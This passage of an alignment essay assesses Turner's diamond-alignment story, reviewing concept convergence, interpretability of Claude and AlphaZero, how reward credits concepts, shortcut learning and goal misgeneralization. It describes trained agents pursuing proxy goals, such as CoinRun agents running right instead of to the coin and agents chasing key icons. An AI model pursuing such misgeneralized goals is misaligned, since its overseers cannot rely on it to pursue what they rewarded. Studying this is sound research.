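This correction is in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that it can remove the global trend because it takes the highest score over many pairs of layers and then corrects that maximum. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Their experiments cover dozens of pretrained vision and language models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that fits the hypothesis less well. Among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, the average CKA score was 0.612 after training, but 0.864 when the weights were random. The paper concludes that learning pushes models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. That may be too strong, because the result is better evidence against relying on raw CKA scores. If untrained networks can score 0.864, raw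 scores mostly measure something other than shared concepts, so a lower score after training doesn't show that the models share few concepts.

The surviving agreement about neighbors gives Turner only some support. Two models could list the same ten rings as the nearest neighbors of a diamond ring even if only one of them separates diamond from glass. These tests also compare models with each other, while the question here is whether a model's concepts match ours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including similarity to the human brain, overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging toward.

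Today's models may be converging on the human record of the world, since they learn from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generated their observations. This would weaken the case that any mind in our universe would develop our concepts, but it would hardly affect Turner's argument, because the designers he describes choose the robot's data and can choose data that people made.

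The robot also acts, and it learns how its actions change what it sees. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have mostly studied convergence in static data such as images and text, and have done little work on models that predict the effects of actions. So there is less evidence about convergence in the kind of system in Turner's story.

### Concepts with words attached

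Researchers can also look inside a single model for concepts that people would recognize, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates a direction in the model's internal activity for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Moving the activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The J-space is the part of the model's activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25 at once, can account for.

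The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. To see how it relates to particular concepts, the researchers recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts. At the median, only 6–7% of the resulting pattern lay in the J-space.

But the small J-space part of a concept's pattern had most of the influence over what the model reported. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and the researchers replaced that item's pattern with another's before the model named its choice. Swapping only the J-space part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest at the same strength. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the new item from re-entering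 the J-space.

Language models have internal representations that match human words and affect what the models do. This supports Turner's existence claim for a system that learns from text. But Sonnet 4.5 went through further training after learning to predict text, so the study doesn't show what prediction alone produces.

The other 93% could also contain human concepts, such as details about elephants or rugby that any person would recognize but no single word captures. The method works from a list of words, so it can't find a concept that has no name, and the basic version misses concepts that need more than one vocabulary item. According to Anthropic's summary, most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

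One of the experiments shows a model using a human concept while the concept's name is absent from its J-space. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and correctly predicted one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech. If a robot's diamond concept worked like this, its designers could miss it even though it was guiding the robot's behavior.

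The opposite mistake is also possible, because the features researchers find depend partly on their method. The Jacobian lens has more directions than the model's activity has dimensions, so the same activity can be broken down in many ways, and Gurnee and colleagues had to choose how many directions to allow in a breakdown. Other methods start from examples of a concept and look for a matching direction. In 2023, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues found that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions. For example, a team that searched for "diamond" using photographs of engagement rings might find a good match without learning how the network responds to rough diamonds.

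### Concepts learned from chess alone

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, is a useful comparison because it learned by playing against itself, without human games, so Turner's second and third reasons don't apply to it. If it has human chess concepts, it learned them from the game, through training that rewarded it for winning and never for using any particular concept.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found human-like concepts in AlphaZero's network, although they were mostly looking for concepts people already had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lacked. They used AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves to find directions in the network that could explain the plans it chose. They kept only the directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human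 games, and that another AI system could learn and use.

The researchers used these to make chess puzzles, which they gave to four of the world's top grandmasters. The players tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to prepare a regrouping on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage.

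This result is mixed evidence for the hypothesis. A learner with no human data found concepts that people use, but it also found some that people had not discovered in centuries of playing the same game with the same goal. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. Schut and colleagues say the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break with traditional principles, and they suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they connect with which positions. If so, AlphaZero may have mostly human concepts but apply them in unusual situations.

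The study also suggests that some concepts are illegible to people only at first. Grandmasters who lacked a concept could begin to use it after seeing examples. But the study tested only four players, and a player can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without grasping the concept the researchers had in mind. The researchers also searched only for concepts that the network stores as a single direction, and they discarded those that another system could not learn, so the players may never have seen the strangest concepts.

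The researchers chose chess partly because it is easy to check whether an idea is good, whereas the designers in the showroom example had no such test. If AlphaZero's odd queen move wins, the players have a reason to work out why.

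## How reward selects one concept among many

Suppose the robot's world model already contains the human concept of a diamond. Whether reward attaches to that concept depends on how the learning rule divides credit among the concepts that were active when the robot approached the diamond. For a very small policy, we can calculate this division exactly.

Say the robot has one decision to make, which is whether to approach an object. A list of numbers x records how active each of its concepts is, and a list of weights w records how far each concept pushes it toward approaching. The robot multiplies each concept's activity by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

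p = sigmoid(w · x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

A total of zero gives p = 50%, and a large positive total brings p close to 100%. Let a be 1 if the robot approaches and 0 if it doesn't. For this policy the factor ∇ log π in the REINFORCE formula works out to (a − p)x, so the update is

Δw = α · R · (a − p) · x

Each concept gains or loses weight in proportion to how active it was, regardless of which concept the trainer had in mind. The factor (a − p) measures how unexpected the action was, so approaching something the robot was already almost certain to approach changes the weights very little.

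### Contrast cases in a small example

This robot and its numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the rule. It has three concepts, "diamond", "shiny" and "object", whose weights all start at zero, and the learning rate α is 1. It approaches a diamond and gets a reward of +1. All three concepts were active and p was 50%, so each weight rises by 0.5. The robot is now more likely to approach a diamond (82%), but also a sapphire (73%) or a chair (62%).

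Contrast cases are meant to fix this. A footnote to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* lists six scenarios: a diamond, a sapphire, nothing at all, five chairs, a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, and a small object that isn't a diamond. Approaching the diamond brings positive reward, the empty scene brings none, and approaching any of the others brings negative reward. Take four of these, starting again from zero weights. The robot approaches once in each, and the designers apply the four updates together:

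| Case | Active concepts | Reward | Diamond | Shiny | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | diamond, shiny, object | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sapphire | shiny, object | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| White shiny stone | shiny, object | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chairs | object | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| New weight | | | **+0.5** | **−0.5** | **−1** |

"Diamond" is the only concept left with a positive weight, as Turner hoped. "Shiny" was active for one reward and two penalties, and "object" for one reward and three penalties.

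After one round, the penalties outnumber the reward, so the total for a diamond is −1 and the robot's chance of approaching one has dropped from 50% to 27%. If the robot keeps choosing for itself, the average update lowers that chance to about 21% over the next few rounds, then raises it again as the robot stops approaching sapphires and chairs.

### A concept nobody can name

Suppose the robot also has a fourth concept that people have no word for. It has strength 2 whenever a diamond is present and is inactive in the other three cases. The same round of training gives it a weight of 1, twice the weight of "diamond". In front of a diamond, it adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the total, four times the 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 that "diamond" adds. The contrast cases don't change its weight because it is inactive in all of them.

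In training, this robot looks better than the one without the extra concept, because it approaches diamonds 73% of the time instead of 27% and avoids sapphires and chairs just as often. But it can fail on objects the designers didn't try. If the fourth concept also responds to a glass pendant on a chandelier, the total for the pendant is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the robot approaches it 62% of the time. If an uncut diamond is too dull to trigger either "shiny" or the fourth concept, its total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the robot approaches it 38% of the time.

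More training on the same cases wouldn't help. The fourth concept is exactly twice as active as "diamond" in every case, so every update changes its weight by twice as much. Its contribution therefore stays four times as large as that of "diamond", however long training lasts.

A contrast case separates two concepts only if they are active in it to different degrees. Designers choose their cases by asking what the robot might confuse with a diamond, so they can deliberately target only concepts they have thought of. They include a sapphire, for example, because they can think of "gem". They may also eliminate some unnamed concepts by luck. If they put the sapphire on the same velvet under the same lamp, the penalty would also apply to a concept that depended on the velvet and the lamp. This is a good reason to change only the object in at least some trials, although Turner suggested modifying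 the scene as well.

The result is sensitive to the assumed strength of 2. At strength 0.5, the fourth concept would contribute only a quarter as much as "diamond". But sixteen concepts at strength 0.5 would together contribute as much as one at strength 2, and a large network has a great many concepts. A commenter under Turner's story similarly argued that gradient descent strengthens every input that would have contributed to the desired result, and suspected that very large networks generalize well because they promote all the relevant hypotheses at once. If so, reward would be unlikely to pick out a single concept.

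### Why Turner expected "diamond" to win

Turner knew that several concepts could fit the rewarded trials, and he gave four reasons to expect the diamond concept to get most of the credit anyway:

1. Training changes a network most easily toward simple rules built from what it already represents, such as his "IF diamond" rule. He expected few other active concepts to separate the rewarded cases from the penalized ones so simply.
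2. The neural tangent kernel, a measure of which behaviors a network learns fastest, seems to adapt to what the network has learned. A network that has already learned to predict human data should therefore form values that are simple extensions of its existing concepts.
3. Designers could put a written label, "diamond", under the diamond to activate the concept more strongly. Turner credits this idea to Charles Foster.
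4. Designers could look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, and then build cases that only the diamond feature separates correctly.

Most of the relevant research trains classifiers, networks that learn from correct answers, while Turner's robot learns from rewards. In the discussion under his story, Turner objected to analyzing his setup as though it had "exact gradients towards a fixed label". But when the small robot earns +1 for an approach, its weights change by (1 − p)x, exactly as a classifier's would if the correct answer were "approach". Evidence about which concepts classifiers learn should therefore carry over fairly well to the early rewarded trials.

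Penalties work differently from rewards. Suppose the robot approaches sapphires 95% of the time. A classifier given the correct answer, "stay away," changes its weights by 0.95 because its prediction was far off. The reward rule changes them by only 0.05 because the approach was already likely. A robot that first learned to approach everything would therefore learn slowly from penalties, so it would help to include contrast cases from the first batch.

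### What counts as simple

There is good evidence for Turner's first reason, that simple rules come first. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each picture showed either a handwritten 0 next to a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 next to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the right answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and large changes to the photograph didn't change their answers. Bigger networks, ensembles of networks and several standard training remedies didn't help. The 2026 paper reports that its method, which keeps the top-ranked components of what a network learns, gets networks to use the photographs.

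Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can have an even stronger bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that this bias is so strong that researchers can construct datasets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy data.

Simplicity bias, the preference for simple rules, helps Turner's case only if the intended rule is the simplest one that works. In the digit experiment, the networks ignored the photograph, which could stand for the concept the designers wanted. It is also unclear what makes a rule simple for a network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn the differences between the averages of each class, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models likewise learn early which word tends to follow which. But according to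 the paper, networks may actually favor patterns that occur unusually often, and simple patterns may just happen to be common. If so, Turner's diamond-rich data would make it easier for reward to select the diamond concept, but also any unnamed pattern that usually accompanies diamonds.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact account. They treat a learner as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

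cost = L + N · D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. L is measured by how quickly a network learns the rule, so a simple rule is one that takes few examples to learn.

Suppose that for the robot, "approach shiny things" takes 10 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per trial, while "approach diamonds" takes 60 bits and wastes nothing. The shiny rule uses fewer total bits for the first 250 trials, and the diamond rule uses fewer after that. If adding more sapphires raised the shiny rule's waste to 0.5 bits per trial, the switch would come after 100 trials. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why contrast cases should work against rival rules that the designers know about, possibly within the 50 to 1,000 trials Turner imagined.

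Marty and colleagues tested their account with networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The images also contained two cues unrelated to the digit's shape. One was the digit's color, which was easy to learn but unreliable. The other was a small watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved from color to shape and, in the runs with watermarks, eventually from shape to watermark. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a sudden jump.

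The watermark is the closest thing in this research to a non-human abstraction, since a list of arbitrary pixel patterns corresponds to no everyday concept. With enough data, the networks came to rely on it because it predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did. If the robot's rewards follow diamonds exactly, no concept can predict them better than "diamond", so this kind of switch wouldn't happen unless the designers made mistakes. But an unnamed concept could fit every trial equally well. Which of the two is favored would then depend only on which rule is shorter to describe, whether there were 50 trials or 50,000.

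Marty and colleagues suggest that training before the rewards begin gives a network information about the world that makes complex rules easier to learn later. If prediction cut "approach diamonds" from 60 bits to 15, that rule would overtake the shiny rule after 25 trials. This is probably the best theoretical support for Turner's first two reasons, although Marty and colleagues offer it as an implication of their theory, and their networks started from random weights. But prediction reduces the bits needed for every useful grouping, including those without names. If "approach things that trigger the fourth concept" fell to 12 bits, it would stay ahead of the diamond rule throughout.

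### Concepts that are easy to extract

The strength of 2 in the small example represents a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies availability directly and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer. A network relies on a shortcut feature because it is readily available, even though it is less predictive than the core feature or fails outside the training data.

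In one experiment on synthetic data, the core feature predicted the right answer 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. The experimenters made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. When the multiple was large enough, networks with nonlinear layers relied more on the shortcut even though it was less accurate. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time produced this bias when its signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones.

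Linear models, however, showed almost no such bias, while the small robot's linear policy gave the stronger concept four times the influence. The results differ because the two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn how much weight to give each one. "Diamond" and the fourth concept never disagree in the robot's trials. If a designer could make them disagree, that would fix the problem in the linear robot, but a deep network might still be biased.

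The effect also appears in image networks. When the color of a circle and the color of a square both indicated the answer, a network favored whichever shape covered more pixels, even if it was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, where networks classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, the background usually matches the bird, and networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing patches of the background or its color made them better at recognizing birds against mismatched backgrounds. Networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also favored backgrounds. Designers can therefore make a rival concept less available if they know what it is.

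These experiments are relevant to Turner's argument from the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures, for any two inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. For the small robot, it is x · x′. Between two diamonds this comes to 7, and 4 of the 7 come from the fourth concept. Researchers break the kernel down into directions, which are patterns of outputs across the training inputs. Each direction has an eigenvalue that sets how quickly the network learns it. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the remaining error along a direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the error along the slower one is still at 63% of its starting value when the error along the faster one has dropped to 1%.

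Turner expects the fast directions to be those that extend familiar concepts like "diamond". In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied the fast directions when most of the training data shares a shortcut. For linear networks, they proved that directions belonging to larger clusters of data have larger eigenvalues. In a small nonlinear network trained on Waterbirds, the fast directions depended mainly on the image background. They also tested a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on other data. On Waterbirds and on a task of identifying whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, the fast directions lined up more closely with the shortcut answer than with the true answer.

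This weakens Turner's argument as evidence for diamonds in particular. A pretrained network's kernel may well favor familiar concepts, but water and forests are as familiar to an image network as birds are. The comparison isn't fully independent, though, because Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut answers by inspecting the trained networks' predictions. About 95% of the examples in their training datasets also shared the shortcut, an imbalance that Turner's contrast cases are meant to prevent. His robot would also have learned to act and to imitate people, which might make objects more prominent in its kernel than in an image classifier's.

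*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified model. If a shortcut sets the main direction in which the data varies, the network learns it very quickly, and noise can obscure a core feature outside the main directions. Turner's account relies on the main components of the batch's gradient pointing toward "IF diamond". According to this theory, the designers would have to make whether a diamond is present one of the largest differences among the training scenes.

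### Gradient starvation

A concept learned early can slow the learning of others, which makes learning speed matter even more. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its simplified setup, one feature is present in every example and another in only some. The network soon uses the common feature to classify nearly all examples correctly, which leaves little error to learn from, so it learns the rarer feature more slowly.

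The same effect appears in the small robot's update because of the factor (a − p). In the first trial with a diamond, p is 50% and the weight of "diamond" rises by 0.5. If the fourth concept then raises the robot's chance of approaching diamonds to 95%, another rewarded trial adds only 0.05 to that weight, and it would take more than ten such trials to match the first gain.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let s be the strength of a feature and z the network's response to it at the end of training. One feature starves another if making the first stronger would make the final response to the second weaker, that is, if

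dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves that this happens for two features in a simplified setting, where the network is very wide, the task has two classes, learning one feature affects learning the other, and the first is stronger. In one experiment, a network learned to separate two curved groups of points. Shifting the groups slightly apart left a narrow gap, so horizontal position alone could separate them. The network then ignored vertical position, although using both positions would have given it a wider margin for error. Longer training, a different optimizer and the usual methods for preventing overfitting didn't change this.

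To counter the effect, the paper proposes penalizing the size of the network's outputs so that the network can't become extremely confident based on one feature. In that experiment, the penalty made the network use both positions. But Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks trained on squared error, the same penalty leaves the shortcut's relative influence unchanged, and they conclude that overconfidence isn't the only cause of shortcuts.

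Gradient starvation can help when the strongest feature is also the right one outside training, because it keeps the network from picking up less useful features. Turner later relies on this effect to protect the diamond concept from more advanced rivals. But it protects whichever concept gets ahead early, so the first few dozen rewards may matter more than the thousands that follow. If the unnamed concept starts out stronger, starvation works against "diamond".

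### Labels and cases designed from the inside

Turner's other two reasons are things designers could do. One is the written label, which makes the right concept more available, and Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. Suppose seeing the word raises the activity of "diamond" from 1 to 3. The first reward then gives the concept a weight of 1.5, so in front of a labeled diamond it adds 4.5 to the total, more than twice the fourth concept's 2. Without the label it adds 1.5, which is three times as much as before but still less than the fourth concept adds.

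But the robot also sees the label, and reward can reinforce approaching that instead of the diamond. Lim and colleagues used a dataset of handwritten digits in which 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, compared with 5% of the others. The larger the patch, the more closely the shortcut lined up with the network's fast directions. A label reading "diamond" would be a similar shortcut, and a robot that had learned to approach it would not find unlabeled diamonds in a mine.

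Designers can anticipate this, since they put the label there, and could penalize the robot for approaching a sapphire labeled "diamond". But the label would probably activate the diamond concept in that case too. If it does so at strength 2, a penalty in the same batch lowers the weight of "diamond" by 1, to 0.5, the weight it would have had without any label.

Looking inside the network is the most promising of the four, because designers could find the fourth concept without a name for it. They would list the features a diamond activates, notice one active at strength 2, and search for other things that activate it. If they found the glass pendant and penalized the robot for approaching it in the same first batch, the fourth concept would lose the weight of 1 it had gained, and "diamond" would keep its 0.5.

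This requires a method that can find concepts without names. The Jacobian lens that Anthropic used on its Claude models starts from a list of words, so it would miss the fourth concept. The designers also need an object that activates the rival but isn't a diamond, and they have to recognize which feature is the diamond one. Two features might both respond to every stone the designers own and differ only on other stones. The designers could then see that there were two candidates but would have to guess which one to reward.

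## What people and small trained agents came to value

Turner's reasons for expecting the diamond concept to win are predictions about a robot nobody has built. But reward has already shaped people and small neural networks that play simple video games, and researchers can study both.

### The argument from people

Pope and Turner think that genes can't directly specify most of what people value. Genes can build a simple circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue. But each person learns the concept of death from experience, and it probably ends up in a different place in each brain, so genes have no fixed place to attach a fear of it. A commenter with a similar view estimated that the connections in an adult brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits and the genome holds about 10⁹, so genes would be able to specify at most a millionth of what those connections can store.

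Adults care about their friends, their children and the truth, though no simple reward circuit detects any of these. If crude rewards can produce values about real things, AI designers may not need to define those things exactly. Turner's example was that people value diamonds without having a precise definition of them. They seem to care about the stone itself, since a buyer who learns that it is glass will be disappointed even though it looks the same.

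People also seem to value these things rather than the reward itself. In experiments, rats with an electrode in the brain's reward system pressed a lever to switch it on until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. Many people know about such electrodes, but hardly anyone wants one. A commenter sympathetic to shard theory thought no other account explained this lack of interest as well. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that people hack their reward systems all the time, through drugs, television, games and social media.

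Both observations fit Pope and Turner's account. The electrode had already rewarded the rats for pressing the lever, which strengthened the pressing, while almost no person has had that reinforcement. This makes the example less reassuring, since people's indifference to the electrode may depend on never having tried it.

Pope made a more ambitious argument in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment. He thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the appearance more exactly, but a person who paints a copy also reproduces things nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. Since we don't know everything that matters about human values, he would rather copy the process that forms them than list their features.

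Pope's case depends on brains and language models learning in similar ways. He pointed out that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reward learning on top. Similar learning processes may still produce different concepts.

### How much genes specify

In October 2022 Miller argued that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too blank. He cited heritability estimates from behavior genetics. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. In a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, average heritability was 49%, and the family environment that siblings share usually had a negligible effect. Political values are about 40% heritable, and moral, religious and economic values are heritable too. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy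 to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thought these findings were hard to reconcile with the idea that genes supply only a few simple rewards at birth.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without being hardcoded. Mathematical ability is probably heritable, but he doubted that evolution had built mathematical knowledge into the brain. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their connections start out. Miller answered that evolution doesn't need to locate a concept to shape behavior around it. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which helps them avoid death. Turner agreed that evolution had shaped people to fear danger, but thought that genes couldn't specify a circuit that responds only to thoughts of death.

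Much of Miller's evidence is compatible with the views of Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory. He counts a system as learning from scratch even if its overall wiring is fixed in advance, as in many artificial networks whose weights start out random. He also thinks the innate reward function changes as the body develops, for example when sex drive rises at puberty. On this view, most of the brain's content is learned, but the rewards that guide the learning are built in and can differ between people and stages of life.

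This matters for the argument from people because the rewards may not be so crude. If evolution spent hundreds of millions of years tuning many separate drives, a designer might need similarly detailed rewards to get similar values. One of shard theory's two founders conceded a similar point, saying that if most of the brain turned out not to learn from scratch, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found and put less weight on the theory's account of how values form.

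The dispute weakens the narrower example of people who value diamonds less. Even if people inherited a taste for bright or rare things, they would still have to learn which stones are diamonds. So the example shows that a learner can come to value a kind of thing that its rewards don't define.

### Why the human case cannot settle whose concepts

The 2024 review that compared shard theory with psychology and neuroscience questioned whether human rewards attach to concepts as reliably as the theory implies. It noted that people can be conditioned to want something without forming any concept of it. In one study, participants searched for circles of particular colors, some of which earned them money. Afterward, the colors that had earned money captured their attention. Reward can thus make a simple sensory feature attractive without the person ever forming a view about why.

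The review also noted that children imitate others from infancy, and that most of the concepts behind adults' long-term plans probably come from what other people say and do. This weakens the argument that crude rewards are enough, since the baby in the juice story also has parents, a language and a culture. But it supports Turner's robot example in one respect, because the robot also learns from people's words and actions.

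Pope told AXRP that people's values are partly a matter of which plans occur to them. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, and doesn't first imagine an explosion that throws her body clear. A person who values their mother's safety also tends to think of plans that people would find acceptable. An artificial agent could share that value and still think of very different plans.

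The more basic problem, as with the juice example, is that a person's concepts are human by definition. If a child's reward attached to some peculiar mixture of juice, a yellow cup and afternoon light, we would call it a quirk, but the mixture would still be a human concept. Observations of people therefore can't show that reward rarely attaches to non-human abstractions. They are evidence that shards attach to things in the learner's world model, but very weak evidence about whether an artificial learner's world model would contain our concepts.

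Animals are a better comparison in this respect. The 2024 review argued that a dog with the same experiences as a person would still end up with quite different values. A commenter objected that a dog can't have the same experiences, because its senses, body and abilities affect what happens to it and what rewards it. On either view, a learner built differently from us may come to value different things in the same house.

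### Coins, cheese and keys

Experiments with artificial agents avoid the problem of human concepts, because the learner isn't human. The best-known ones are several years old and used small networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on modified versions of games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agents saw only pixels and learned by a policy-gradient method. The researchers then changed one thing about the levels to see what the agents had been pursuing.

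| Game | Reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in random places | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze, version 1 | Reaching a piece of cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in random places | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, version 2 | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line in random places | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
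| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

All four learned targets have short English names, but people had thought of most of those names in advance. The first maze implements an idea that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had published in 2020, and Keys and Chests follows a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Since people had already described the rival goal in both games, it isn't surprising that they could describe what the agents did. In the second maze, the researchers knew the two candidates were color and shape, but nothing in the training levels favored either, so they could tell which one the agent had learned only after testing it.

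In CoinRun, the coin always lay beside a tall wall, so the agent might have learned "move right" or "go to the wall". To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues later let the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". But their training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, and its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall. Those estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. One training run had therefore given two parts of the same system different targets other than the coin.

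The name given to an agent's target may not quite fit, as in the game Keys and Chests. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. "Collect keys" describes most of its behavior, but its target also included pictures that no player would call keys. If the display had been hidden, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the name.

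Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R, which gives the path the probability

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where the sum runs over a list of candidate goals and η(R) is how likely each goal was beforehand. The other explanation is that the agent is following a fixed policy without any goal. They tried this in a small grid where every open square was a candidate goal. An agent that went reliably to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal. One that had memorized a single route and then got lost had a probability of about 7%.

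The test compares goals on a list, and the list can be complete for a small grid. Nobody could list every possible goal for Turner's robot, and goals based on unnamed concepts are the most likely to be missing. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible starting probabilities for goals is generally hard in larger environments.

### How much variety is enough

CoinRun agents may respond slightly to the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent running past will sometimes touch the coin by accident. The small difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

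Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalized far better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to seek coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a growing region of the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

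These results support Turner's use of contrast cases, but two differences limit how far they apply to his robot. The researchers had created the proxy themselves, so they knew which feature to vary. The agents also had no earlier stage of self-supervised learning, so they had no existing concept of a coin for reward to strengthen. Turner expects that stage to be decisive, and these experiments don't test it.

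*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examined the inside of a CoinRun agent and proposed that interpretable features arise when training is diverse enough. If this holds widely, designers could make legible concepts more likely by varying the robot's world. But the hypothesis is about which features exist, and Langosco's results show that the kind of variety also affects which features reward selects. Langosco's agents kept meeting new layouts, with walls and enemies in different places, and still didn't learn to pursue the coin. A network could contain a readable coin detector and decide where to go without using it.

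### Inside the maze network

Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues then studied one of Langosco's maze networks more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network had 3.5 million weights and had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and tried to predict which the network would choose.

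Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the top right corner, from the point where the paths split to the cheese in a straight line, and from that point to the cheese in steps. The straight-line distance still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if walls made the route long. This dependence on context fits shard theory well.

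Next the researchers looked for where the network represented the cheese. About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. By looking at these channels, they found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

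The researchers could also steer the network by hand. Setting one number out of 32,768 to a high value often made it head for the matching part of the maze as though cheese were there. This didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the usual route to the top right corner. On a measure of how readily the network went to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all eleven scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that the researchers didn't find.

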